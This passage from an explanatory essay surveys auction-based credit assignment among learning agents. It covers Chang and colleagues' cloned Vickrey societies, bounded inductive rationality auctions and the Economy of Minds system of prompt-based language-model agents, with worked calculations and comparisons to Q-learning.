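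The cloned agents' bids came closest to the four rewards, and their system was also the best at choosing actions. The second-price agents without clones made more scattered bids, which Chang and colleagues attribute to a lack of competition. Under the second-price rule, if its rivals bid truthfully, the agent worth 0.6 earns the same with any bid between 0.4 and 0.8, because it beats the two weaker agents and loses to the best one either way. When a clone also bids about 0.6, the agent no longer has this range of equally good bids.

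The scattered bids did no harm here, because the task ends after one action. In a longer task, they would also determine what earlier agents earn.

### Chain and its bubbles

Chain has six states in a row. The system starts at the left end and earns its only reward, 0.8, if it reaches the right end within 20 steps. One kind of agent moves it left and the other moves it right. The experiment covered all three payment rules, with and without clones.

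Without clones, agents learned to bid close to zero under both rules that conserve money, first-price and credit-conserving Vickrey. First-price bidders did so because each gained by paying less. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, a short calculation shows that even perfectly truthful agents would bid close to zero.

Let x₄ be the second-highest bid in the last state before the goal, and x₃ the second-highest bid one state earlier. In the last state, Right's action is worth 0.8, and Left's is worth γ · x₃, because Left can sell the earlier state for x₃. The second-highest bid can't exceed Left's bid, so x₄ ≤ γ · x₃. In the earlier state, Right can sell the last state for x₄, so x₃ ≤ γ · x₄. Together these give x₃ ≤ γ² · x₃, which is possible only if x₃ is zero. All the prices further left are then zero too. Only Right's bid in the last state reflects the reward of 0.8, and no buyer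 ever pays that bid.

With clones, both rules that conserve credit passed the reward back along the row, and bids came closer to the Q-values under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule than under the first-price rule.

Agents under the ordinary Vickrey rule also learned to bid close to their Q-values, with or without clones. Yet Left often outbid Right, although the best plan is to keep moving right. Both can happen because the two actions have similar Q-values. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues list, and ignoring the step limit, moving right from the last state is worth 0.8. Moving left there delays the reward by two steps, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.99², or 0.784. A bubble that inflates Left's bid by just over 2% is therefore enough to make the system move left.

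No system without clones found the best policy. The cloned system with the credit-conserving Vickrey rule needed the fewest samples to learn it.

### The loop in Duality

The Duality environment tests what happens without clones when agents bid truthfully and money is conserved. The system starts in a middle state, with another state to its right and a trap to its left that brings endless losses.

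| State | If Left acts | If Right acts |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | fall into the trap | reward 0.5, go to the right-hand state |
| Right-hand | reward 0.5, go to the middle | reward 0.3, stay |

The best plan is to alternate between the two states, which earns 0.5 per step. But Left bids zero in the middle state, because winning there would be disastrous. That zero is the second-highest bid, so an agent that sells the middle state gets nothing for it.

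In the right-hand state, without discounting, winning the auction is worth 0.5 to Left, which collects a reward of 0.5 and then sells the middle state for zero. Right collects only 0.3, but it can sell the right-hand state again for Left's bid of 0.5, so winning is worth 0.8 to Right. Right therefore wins every auction, and the system stays in the right-hand state, earning 0.3 per step.

Chang and colleagues also work through the discounted case. By their formula, the loop disappears with these rewards only if γ is below 0.4, so mild discounting doesn't remove it. They also give a general condition for when alternating is better, which is that the reward for staying is less than the sum of the other two rewards. But alternating takes two steps, so the correct condition is that the reward for staying is less than the average of the other two, which is also true here.

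In training, the agents without clones learned to stay in the loop, as the calculation predicts. With clones, the middle state sold for a high price, Left learned to bid high in the right-hand state, and the system earned more.

### Turning digits the right way up

In Mental Rotation, each agent applies a fixed image operation. Two of the agents rotate an image and four shift it, and each has a clone. The images are handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that have been rotated by 60 degrees in either direction and shifted up, down, left or right. The system has to undo these changes so that an existing classifier can recognize the digit. It earns 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 otherwise.

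The system reached a mean return of 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Its agents had to bid on a wide variety of images. Multiplying 60,000 digits by the eight possible changes gives 480,000, though the paper gives the product as 240,000. The result shows that the bidding networks can handle far more states than they could learn one at a time. It doesn't show that an auction is a good way to choose the operations, because the paper gives no score for a central policy on the same task.

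These are all small tasks from 2020. The first three have a handful of states and two or four kinds of action, and each result in the paper is an average of three or five training runs.

### Why an equilibrium may not attract learners

The experiments matter because the existence of an equilibrium doesn't prove that learners reach it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent that treats the others as part of its environment faces an ordinary decision problem only while the others stay fixed, which they don't while they are learning. The monograph also lists results showing that no "uncoupled" learning procedure, in which each learner adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

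Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) found in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that learners can fail to learn the truthful bid even in a single second-price auction, where it is the best bid whatever the rivals do. They study two bidders whose values stay the same over many rounds. Each uses an algorithm that shifts probability towards bids that would have earned more in the past.

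The stronger bidder soon learns to bid above the weaker one's value and wins every time. From then on, the weaker bidder earns zero whatever it bids, so it has no incentive to raise its bid to its true value. If the stronger bidder learns at least as fast, the weaker one's bid stays below its value on average, however long they play, but if the weaker one learns faster, it learns to bid its true value.

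In contrast, the earlier *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) found that similar learners converge to truthful bids in second-price auctions. But there the bidders' values are redrawn at random each round, so each bidder sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that learning depends mainly on whether the ranking of the bidders stays the same.

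In an economy of agents, the ranking in a given state becomes fairly stable once later prices have settled, and a stable ranking is the harder case. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, a runner-up that bids too little also reduces the seller's income.

Clones probably help with this problem too. When two agents have the same value and draw their bids at random, each wins about half of the auctions between them, so both keep getting information. Leaving agents out at random in the bandit task had a similar effect.

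Aggarwal and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, an auction that sometimes lets a lower bidder win. The drawback is that a worse agent then acts, and Hayek3 did very badly when Baum and Durdanovic drew every winner at random. Using a little randomness early in training is a more reasonable compromise.

### Side by side with Q-learning

Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning solve the same credit assignment problem without a market, by estimating future reward and correcting the estimates after each step. As before, b₁ is the highest bid in a state and b₂ the second-highest.

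| Method | Signal after one step |
|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) |
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |
| First-price winner's profit | r + γ · b₁(s′) − b₁(s) |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey winner's profit | r + γ · b₂(s′) − b₂(s) |

The signal in the first two rows is an error, the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The learner moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one:

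Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If we replace the Q-values with bids, the error in the brackets equals the winner's profit in a first-price auction.

Q-learning treats this number as an error and tries to bring it to zero, while a market agent treats it as profit and tries to make it as large as possible. Suppose winning is worth 10 to an agent that bids 6, and its highest rival bids 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q-learning would have an error of 4 and raise the estimate from 6 to 6.4. A first-price agent would earn a profit of 4, but it could have earned 5.90 by bidding 4.10, so it has a reason to lower its bid. A second-price agent would earn 6, as it would with any other winning bid, so it has no reason to change its bid until a rival's bid comes closer.

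So Q-learning gets more information from each trial. It learns from one success that its estimate was too low and by how much. A profit-seeking agent has to find this out by comparing many random bids.

Holland's bucket brigade, where agents don't choose their bids, is closer to Q-learning. The rule in the earlier example had a strength of 80 and paid a quarter of it, or 20. If it then receives 24, its strength becomes 84 and its next bid is 21. The bid has moved a quarter of the way from 20 to 24, as it would in temporal-difference learning with a learning rate of 0.25. The bucket brigade shares some properties with temporal-difference methods, but Chang and colleagues point out that Richard Sutton's 1988 convergence proof for those methods doesn't account for competition between agents.

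This suggests a simpler design for programs written entirely by one person, in which each module updates its bid with the Q-learning rule and the highest bidder acts. No module will shade its bid, because none is trained to make a profit. Truthful auctions become useful when bidders adjust their bids in their own interest.

At the truthful equilibrium with clones, the two approaches agree completely, with bids equal to Q-values and prices equal to state values. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* also sets out this correspondence. An agent's profit from buying the right to act is Q(s, a) − V(s), which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the earlier example with rooms A and B, the right to act at the start would sell for 9, while Left's Q-value there is 4.6, so Left would lose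 4.4 if it bought the right.

### Does the market help a system adapt?

Since an auction can at best recover the Q-values, any benefit has to come from how the system is built or how it learns. Chang and colleagues looked for such a benefit in a task called Two Rooms, where the system must pass through a red door and reach a coloured square.

The agents learn when to use three pre-trained routines, which open the door, go to the green square, and go to the blue square. The routines themselves stay fixed. At first only the green square brings a reward. After the agents have trained on this task, the reward moves to the blue square and training continues.

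Two central policies served as baselines. One chose among the same three routines as the auction, and the other had to choose every small movement itself. The policy without routines couldn't solve even the first task. The auction learned that task with fewer samples than the policy with routines, and adapted much faster when the reward moved.

Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because each agent learns from its own trades, whereas training a central policy on a new goal may change parameters that should have stayed the same. In support, they found that more of the central policy's weights changed, and by larger amounts. They call this result "suggestive" and say the analysis is not comprehensive, which is justified because it covers only three training runs on one small task.

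The agent that opens the door learns locally, but from prices that depend on the other agents. It earns its money by selling the second room. When the green square stops giving reward, bids for that room fall until the blue agent learns to raise them, so the door agent's income falls too.

In 2021, Chang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They built tasks with two or three decisions, let the system learn a solution, and then changed one decision in it. They tried both ordinary PPO and a version with a separate network for each action. If separate networks fully explained the auction's success, this version should have done as well as the auction.

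The auction adapted faster than both PPO versions in all nine cases, although the three methods had learned the original tasks at similar speeds. The gap was largest when only the last of three decisions changed, with the auction 13.9 times as efficient as ordinary PPO. The PPO version with separate networks was slower because, as its bids show, it first unlearned the two earlier decisions, which were still right, and then had to relearn them.

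In PPO, making one action more likely makes others less likely, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. PPO's training signal can also combine the results of several steps. In the auction, a winner's signal depends only on its reward and the bids before and after its action.

A second experiment gave a less clear result. It trained each system on one task, then on another that needed different actions, and then on the first again. The auction relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO. But PPO with separate networks seemed to do as well as the auction, so the separate networks probably prevented the forgetting here, rather than the separate training signals.

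Neither experiment shows that the auction improves on Q-learning. Chang and colleagues classify the cloned Vickrey society as a single-step temporal-difference method. They prove that such methods keep the training signals for different decisions independent as long as the sequence of states has no cycles. Q-learning with a table of values already has this modularity, and they write that it would be "straightforward" to extend it to neural-network versions by using a separate network for each action. They didn't test that version of Q-learning, which is the comparison we would need.

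### What else a market can add

Q-learning normally chooses from a fixed list of actions. An economy like Hayek's also searches for new actions, because new agents can enter and, as *Economy of Minds* describes, wealth builds up in agents whose actions make later success possible.

Wealth also limits mistakes, because an agent that keeps overbidding eventually runs out of money. Basic Q-learning doesn't remove an action whose value estimate is often wrong. However, the wealth limit can also stop an agent with little money from bidding what a good action is worth.

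The experiments of Chang and colleagues test neither feature, because their population is fixed and agents can bid without holding any money. Clones would also make wealth less informative. With clones, the best agent would make no profit at the truthful equilibrium, and neither would an agent that never wins, so their wealth wouldn't show which one to keep. Selecting agents by wealth therefore requires good agents to make some profit, which they do only while their rivals are worse than they are.

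Long routines like those in Hayek3, another apparent advantage of a market, don't require one either. Reinforcement learning has a framework called options for actions that take several steps, and the central policy in Two Rooms used the same routines as the auction.

### From one right to many goods

In the auctions described so far, one agent at a time owns the whole state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep market" and propose a "wide market", in which the state consists of many goods. Agents buy some of each good and transform only what they own. A smelter, for example, would bid for iron ore without having to value the rest of the world. Several agents could also act at once.

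They give a formula for what an agent should offer for its inputs:

price offered for inputs = extra output from one more unit of input × price of the output

With several goods, the first factor is a table of derivatives, one for each pair of input and output. If a smelter gets 0.9 units of steel from each unit of ore, and steel sells for 10 per unit, it should offer 9 per unit of ore. Repeating this calculation from the final consumers back to the raw materials gives all the prices. It has the same form as backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each part of a neural network affects its error.

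The paper also proves that a deep market can reproduce the output of any fully connected neural network with a common type of unit. In the proof, each layer becomes an action, and the agents that hold the right parameters start with all the wealth. Because the proof sets this up by hand, it doesn't show that trading would find those parameters.

The proof's reward is the negative of the network's error, so it is never positive. An agent that pays anything to compute the last layer therefore loses money, even if its parameters are the best available. Adding a constant bonus to the reward could fix this, but someone would have to choose its size.

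Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge the main practical problems. Prices for many related goods can be very hard to compute, so they assume a procedure that finds them. Searching blindly through possible agents is less efficient than following gradients. They also call for proofs of when such markets converge, and they report no experiments.

### A test of price recursion

A later essay, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, develops the same idea with a model in which goods flow through a network of factories to consumers. Each factory sends a share of its goods along each route. The price of a good at a factory is what one more unit there would add to the consumers' total benefit. In reinforcement learning terms, the shares are the policy, the price at a destination is the value of an action, and the average price a factory receives is the value of a state.

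The essay claims that a chain of factories is equivalent to a neural network. If each factory adjusts its production to increase its own profit at the given prices, the chain changes exactly as it would under ordinary gradient training. For markets in general, the essay proposes that routes with above-average revenue gain a larger share, and it shows that the total benefit then never falls. It links the resulting equilibrium to the optimal policy in reinforcement learning.

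We can test this last claim with a small calculation that isn't in the essay. Suppose a starting point can send a good to X, where a consumer values it at 6, or to Y. From Y, the good can go to a consumer who values it at 10, or to waste. The best plan is to send everything through Y to that consumer.

At first, the starting point sends half its goods to X and half to Y, and Y wastes nine tenths of what it gets. One unit at Y is worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 6 at X, so the starting point begins to send less to Y. Meanwhile, Y improves its own routing, but under the essay's rule, how fast it improves depends on its revenue, and so on how many goods pass through it. As fewer goods arrive, Y learns more slowly.

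When we solve the equations for these numbers, the share that Y sends to the consumer rises from 10% to about 43% and then stops. Y's price levels off at 4.3, still below 6, and all the goods end up at X. The total benefit rises throughout, from 3.5 to 6, but the market settles there even though the optimal policy would have earned 10.

The failure comes from using an average as the state value. Y's price depends on how it currently divides its goods, including what it wastes. Q-learning uses the largest Q-value instead, so once it has learned that one route from Y leads to 10, the other route no longer lowers its estimate of Y's value. An auction for the right to act works the same way, because the highest bid sets the price and a wasteful agent loses the auction.

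The problem in this example would also disappear if Y updated in response to the price of each unit instead of its total revenue. Y would then keep improving even with few goods, and the flow would eventually return. The essay concedes that the original rule is an assumption, and that justifying it would require a model of agents with their own objectives and limited wealth.

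## Can an auction for control work when no bidder knows what actions are worth?

The proofs about truthful bidding describe an equilibrium in which every agent already knows what winning is worth to it. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) design an auction for bidders that may never know this. The bidders are programs with limited computing power, the same decision may never come up twice, and some decisions depend on facts that no program can work out in time.

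They call each bidder a hypothesis and the whole learner an agent. We'll also call the bidders hypotheses, but we'll still call the whole learner the system. A system that meets their standard is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

### Decisions that nobody can evaluate

In each round, the system picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume there is a fact about this. The system aims only for a high reward in the current round. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld gives the example of a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 days. Under this theory, the system should still take the box.

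Some options are hard to evaluate because the calculation takes too long. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise, while another gives 0.6 for certain. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that a decision-maker knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it provides no way to choose without calculating the digit. No realistic program could do that, so a sensible one would treat the digit like a coin flip and take the 0.6.

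Other options have no fixed value because their reward depends on the choice itself. In a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The risky option gives 1 if the system's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A system that knew it would choose the safe option would conclude that the risky one gives 1, switch to it, and get 0. Games create the same circularity because each player's reward depends on what the others predict about it.

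### What the criterion requires

Oesterheld and colleagues judge a system relative to a chosen class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The system also chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get.

The criterion has two parts. First, the system must not overestimate in the long run, meaning that the average of estimate minus reward over many rounds must approach zero or stay below it.

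Second, the system must have evidence against any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the system's own estimate. It has to try out the hypothesis's recommendation in some of the rounds, and in these tests the sum

record = sum of (reward − promise)

has to fall towards minus infinity. A hypothesis that keeps its promises has a record of zero or more, so the system can't ignore it forever. Sooner or later, the system's estimate has to be at least as high as what that hypothesis promises.

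Either part is easy to satisfy alone. A system that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never needs any evidence, because no hypothesis can promise more. To satisfy both parts, a system must have estimates at least as high as every reliable promise and an average reward at least as high as its estimates.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a new, distant digit of π and a sure amount x, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. The reward always matches the promise, so the system's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the system can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises. The estimate must then be at least 0.49 as well.

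With similar hypotheses that promise 0.499 and values ever closer to 0.5, the estimate has to approach the larger of x and 0.5. To earn that much, the system must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

If the system ignored promises and followed whichever hypothesis had earned the highest average reward, it could follow the worse one. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward equals the number chosen. One hypothesis picks the largest number. The other picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the system happens to test the first mainly in rounds where every number is below 0.5, and the second mainly in rounds with at least one number above 0.5, the second will have the higher average even though it is worse. Promises correct for this because they vary with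 the options in each round.

### The auction

Each hypothesis has some wealth, which can start at zero. A round goes as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The system follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as the estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid to the house and receives the reward.
4. The house gives every hypothesis, including the losers, a small allowance.

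Over time, the allowance must give each hypothesis an unlimited total, but the average amount the house gives out per round must fall to zero. The paper's example is an allowance of 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the house gives out only about 1.64/n in round n, which is 1.64 in the first round and 0.0164 in the hundredth. Each hypothesis's total still grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

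A made-up run with two hypotheses, Honest and Boastful, shows how this works. In every round, one option gives a reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.2. Honest recommends the better option and promises 0.6, while Boastful recommends the worse one and promises 0.9. Each receives 1/n just before the auction in round n, so both can bid from the start.

| Round | Honest's bid | Boastful's wealth | Boastful's bid | Winner | Reward | Boastful's wealth afterwards |
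|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 | Honest | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Honest | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Honest | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Boastful | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Honest breaks even whenever it wins, but Boastful loses money whenever it wins and then has to save up more than 0.4 in allowance before it can outbid Honest again. Saving takes longer as the allowance shrinks, so Boastful wins 10 of the first 100 rounds but only 5 of the next 900. The average reward rises from 0.56 after 100 rounds to 0.594 after 1,000.

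By then, Boastful has received about 7.5 units of allowance and lost about 6.9. It can't lose more than it receives, because it can't bid more than it holds. The same is true of any set of hypotheses, so

sum of (estimate − reward) ≤ total allowance

Since the average allowance per round falls to zero, so does any average overestimate, which proves the first part of the criterion.

For the second part, suppose the system keeps rejecting a hypothesis forever. In each round where it is rejected, the hypothesis must have less wealth than it promises, and so less than 1, or it would have won. But its total allowance grows without limit. It can only have lost that money by winning auctions and earning less than it bid, which is the evidence the criterion requires.

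The allowance also protects good hypotheses from bad luck. If an option pays 1 with a probability of 0.7, a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.65 will make money in the long run. But the option might pay nothing the first time the hypothesis wins the auction, leaving the hypothesis with no money. The allowance eventually gives it another chance, which is why the total allowance has to be unlimited.

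This is a first-price auction, but bid shading does little harm. The hypotheses are fixed programs that don't adjust their bids to make a profit. If one promises 0.5 for an option worth 0.6, another in a large enough class will outbid it by promising 0.59. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this payment rule mainly for simplicity and write that a second-price auction would work just as well.

### What does the theory guarantee?

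The most basic guarantee applies when, in each round, some option would give the system a reward of at least L, and a program in the class can identify that option and compute L. The system's long-run average reward will then be at least the average of L. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, L is 0.5, so the share of rounds in which the system doesn't take the safe option tends to zero.

A similar result holds when an option's payoffs are independent random draws and an efficient program can compute their means. With probability 1, the system's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average of those means.

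The theory also covers payoffs that only look random, such as the digits of π, provided that no program within a given time limit can select in advance an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from the stated mean. The limit must be long enough to cover the system itself, not just its hypotheses. Otherwise, the system might happen to test a hypothesis mostly in rounds where the digit is 0, and so reject it when it should be trusted.

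All these guarantees concern long-run averages. They don't bound how long learning takes, and the system never stops making odd choices. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA asked repeatedly to price a bet on a coin flip would give every possible answer infinitely often, though it would give the same answer in nearly all rounds.

This criterion differs from regret minimization, a common standard that compares what a learner earned with what the best fixed adviser would have earned in the same rounds. That comparison treats the rewards of untaken options as fixed, which can give strange results when the environment predicts what the learner will do.

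Suppose p is the probability that the system takes option A. Option A gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and option B gives p/4 more. Always taking A earns 0.75 per round, and always taking B earns 0.25. But always taking A has a regret of 0.25 per round, because B would have given 1, while always taking B has no regret. A system that minimizes regret therefore earns a third as much as one that always takes A. A BRIA that doesn't randomize would learn to take A, because following a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.75 always yields that reward. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and the researchers acknowledge that philosophers disagree about which choice is rational.

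### Two systems in one game

In a game, the reward for an action depends on what another learner does. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can nevertheless settle on cooperation in nearly all rounds, or come close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a fixed action (0.3 here). No BRIA whose class of hypotheses includes the simplest ones will average less than that guaranteed amount in the long run.

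The proof constructs two systems that coordinate their tests. Both usually cooperate and estimate a reward of, say, 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.8 must be tested, but the first system tests it only in rounds where the second also defects. Each test then yields 0.3, which is 0.5 less than predicted, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.5 each time.

This shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but it doesn't show that ordinary BRIAs would learn to cooperate. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing against an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because the copy always makes the same choice. Cooperation breaks down if hypotheses can choose to defect in rounds where the other system is unlikely to defect. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the systems generally learned to defect.

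The paper's conclusion claims that the theory justifies Nash equilibrium play, but the theorem allows far more than Nash equilibria. According to Oesterheld, different versions of the paper contain different results about games, and he was still unsure which conclusion was right.

### Why doesn't the outside money ruin the result?

When Baum and Durdanovic gave new agents money from outside the economy, cooperation in the Hayek machine collapsed. A BRIA's auction depends on outside money, but that money goes to different recipients.

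The Hayek machine's sellers could profit when a newcomer overpaid, but in a BRIA no one sells a state to a successor. Boastful's 6.9 units went back to the house, so no other hypothesis could earn them by luring Boastful into bidding. Apart from its allowance, a hypothesis can get money only from the reward that follows its own recommendation.

The house also limits how much money it hands out. A fixed subsidy continues for as long as new agents arrive, but a BRIA's average allowance falls to zero, so its experiments take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

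### Long plans and the hyena problem

Without resale, however, the auction can't pass credit back to earlier actions. If fetching a key brings no immediate reward, a hypothesis that recommends fetching it can accurately promise only 0, even if the key opens the door to a valuable room. In the Hayek machine, the agent that opens the door could pay the agent that fetched the key.

One way around this is to treat a whole episode as a single decision, so that each hypothesis recommends a complete policy. This fits the theory, but the hypothesis must then do all the credit assignment within the episode. Oesterheld also suggested to Filan that each winner could receive the discounted sum of later rewards, paid out as they arrive. He thought this would probably work but hadn't analysed it in detail.

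He also pointed out that a hypothesis with a good plan may not win every later auction, because the system keeps testing bad hypotheses. If such tests take up 1% of rounds and any one of them ruins a 50-step plan, the plan succeeds only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The hypothesis therefore has to lower its promise, and may then lose to one with a worse but shorter plan.

The forum post *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which grew out of discussions with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, considers letting hypotheses buy control of several steps at once. The designer must then decide whether a plan's owner has to sell when someone offers more than the owner paid. If the owner can refuse, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy long stretches of control cheaply and use the income to keep others out.

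The post describes a different failure that occurs when the owner must sell. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip and then a reward of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10. After the flip, a "hyena" offers slightly more than 10 if the coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. The first buyer then gets about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of about 7.5. It will bid no more than that, so the system would choose a rival action worth only 8.

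This is a problem of property rights. In the Hayek machine, an owner with enough money could bid 15 after heads and keep the reward. Competition would help too, since several hyenas would bid the price up towards 15. The post suggests letting the first buyer make bids that depend on the coin, but the buyer would then have to track details it otherwise wouldn't need. It also suggests a separate prediction market to supply accurate beliefs, though it would be hard to make the market focus on questions that matter for decisions.

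### Speed and cost

How fast a BRIA learns depends on how soon a good hypothesis gets enough money, and on how much money the bad ones get in the meantime. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n, the tenth hypothesis receives a hundredth as much as the first. If it never won an auction, it would need more than 10²⁵ rounds to save 0.6, the amount needed to match Honest.

An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies both conditions and cuts the wait to about 950 rounds. But by then the house has given out an average of 0.10 per round instead of 0.013, so bad hypotheses can waste about eight times as much.

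Some of this waste is unavoidable because the system can test advice only by following it. Oesterheld and colleagues were partly inspired by logical induction, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and others in which simple programs bet on mathematical claims. A new trader in that market can show that its predictions are good with tiny bets that hardly move the price, because everyone eventually learns whether each claim was true. A BRIA has no such low-risk test, so if a hypothesis recommends something disastrous, the system will occasionally do it.

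The auction needs little computation, since the system only has to run the funded hypotheses, find the highest bid and update each hypothesis's wealth. If each hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the whole system can run within that limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as the designer likes.

The system needs the extra factor. If it ran within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, always recommend an option other than the one the system chooses, and promise a reward of 1. The system would then reject this hypothesis forever without testing it.

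But the system has to add new hypotheses slowly to keep the factor small, so a good one far down the list may wait a very long time for its first allowance. Unlike the Hayek machine, which mutated its rich agents, a BRIA works through a fixed list, so success with one hypothesis doesn't help it find better ones. The 2023 paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it leaves open whether the theory can help build better practical systems.

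## Can a Hayek-style economy coordinate language models?

The Hayek machine stopped improving when random mutation could no longer find useful new agents, and a BRIA can only work through a fixed list of hypotheses. A language model can instead read a record of what went wrong and write a better agent in plain English. *Economy of Minds* combines this ability with Hayek4's auctions. A group led by Zhenting Qi and Yilun Du at Harvard released the paper in June 2026 and later revised it.

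### Agents made of prompts

An agent in this system has a wake-up prompt, an action prompt, a fixed bid and some wealth. All the agents on a task use the same language model, whose weights never change, so they differ mainly in their prompts. In some tasks, the designers also give them different tools.

At each step, the model runs every agent's wake-up prompt to decide whether that agent should act. As in the Hayek machine, the highest bidder among the agents that wake up pays the previous winner and then acts, for example by searching the web or writing the next part of a derivation. In the pseudocode, the last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task, so the others get their share only by selling the right to act to the next winner.

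Hayek3's agents computed a new bid for every state. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes agents that estimate how well suited they are and bid accordingly, but the estimate is only a yes or a no. An agent makes the same bid whenever it wakes up, so only the wake-up prompt responds to the situation. On one protein-purification problem, the system used only three of its 14 agents: a planner, an executor and an answering agent. The verifiers stayed out because their wake-up prompts returned "no", not because they bid too little.

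During testing, the program freezes the prompts and bids and turns off all payments. The trained system is then a ranked list of agents, and the highest-ranked agent that wakes up acts.

The designers also set part of the order by hand. In the scientific research task, agents with the same role can't act twice in a row, and a separate rule restricts who can give the final answer. In the data-transfer task, only agents labelled "Finalizer" can bid near the end.

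### Why newcomers bid just above their rivals

The program sets a new agent's bid the first time the agent wakes up, and never changes it:

newcomer's bid = highest competing bid + a small random amount

An untested agent has no record of what its actions are worth, and it can't build one if it keeps losing auctions. This rule guarantees that it wins its first auction. It pays only slightly more than its strongest rival would have, so it can survive if it does the job about as well. A much higher bid would also guarantee a test, but it might bankrupt a useful agent.

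Kwee and colleagues used almost the same rule in their version of Hayek4, where it slowed learning because every newcomer interrupted a working system. Fixed bids also mean that if several agents wake up in the same situations, each newcomer ranks above all the older ones, so the youngest agent that hasn't gone bankrupt always has control.

Suppose an old executor bids 5 and earns 10 each time it wins. A newcomer bids 5.10 but earns only 7. The newcomer profits by 1.90 per win and stays, while the old executor stops winning because it can't raise its bid. The system recovers only if the program creates a new copy of the old executor, which would bid just over 5.10.

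### Rent, bankruptcy and rewritten prompts

Each agent pays rent periodically, because otherwise an agent that never won an auction would keep its starting money and stay forever. The program removes agents that run out of money and creates new ones in two ways. "Exploitation" makes a modified copy of the richest agent. "Exploration" has the language model correct the prompt of an agent that failed.

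If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the program removes it, restores the survivors' wealth to what it was before the task, and runs the task again. It repeats this up to a set number of times.

The rewritten prompts are easy to read, unlike the code that Hayek2 evolved. In the data-transfer task, an agent called Evaluator was running resource-intensive scoring on programs that hadn't improved. Its successor's prompt included an instruction to run less demanding checks first. In the scientific task, the executor's prompt grew from four instructions to eight. One new instruction was to compare the number of independent equations with the number of unknowns before starting a calculation. Descendants of this executor took part in nine of the eleven successful training episodes.

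This history suggests that the changes were useful, but *Economy of Minds* acknowledges that it isn't a controlled test of any particular instruction. The evidence that better prompts shortened the workflow is also mixed. The first success listed took three steps and another early one took ten, and the later successes also included one of three steps and one of ten.

### Does the economy satisfy Baum's conditions?

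One agent at a time controls the task, so the system meets Baum's first condition, that everything has an owner. It doesn't fully meet the second, that trade is voluntary. In the Hayek machine, an owner could refuse a low offer by outbidding it. Here the owner can't raise its bid, and it can't bid at all unless it wakes up again. Suppose a planner pays 4 and writes a plan that should lead to a reward of 10, but the only agent that wakes up next bids 2. The planner has to accept and loses 2.

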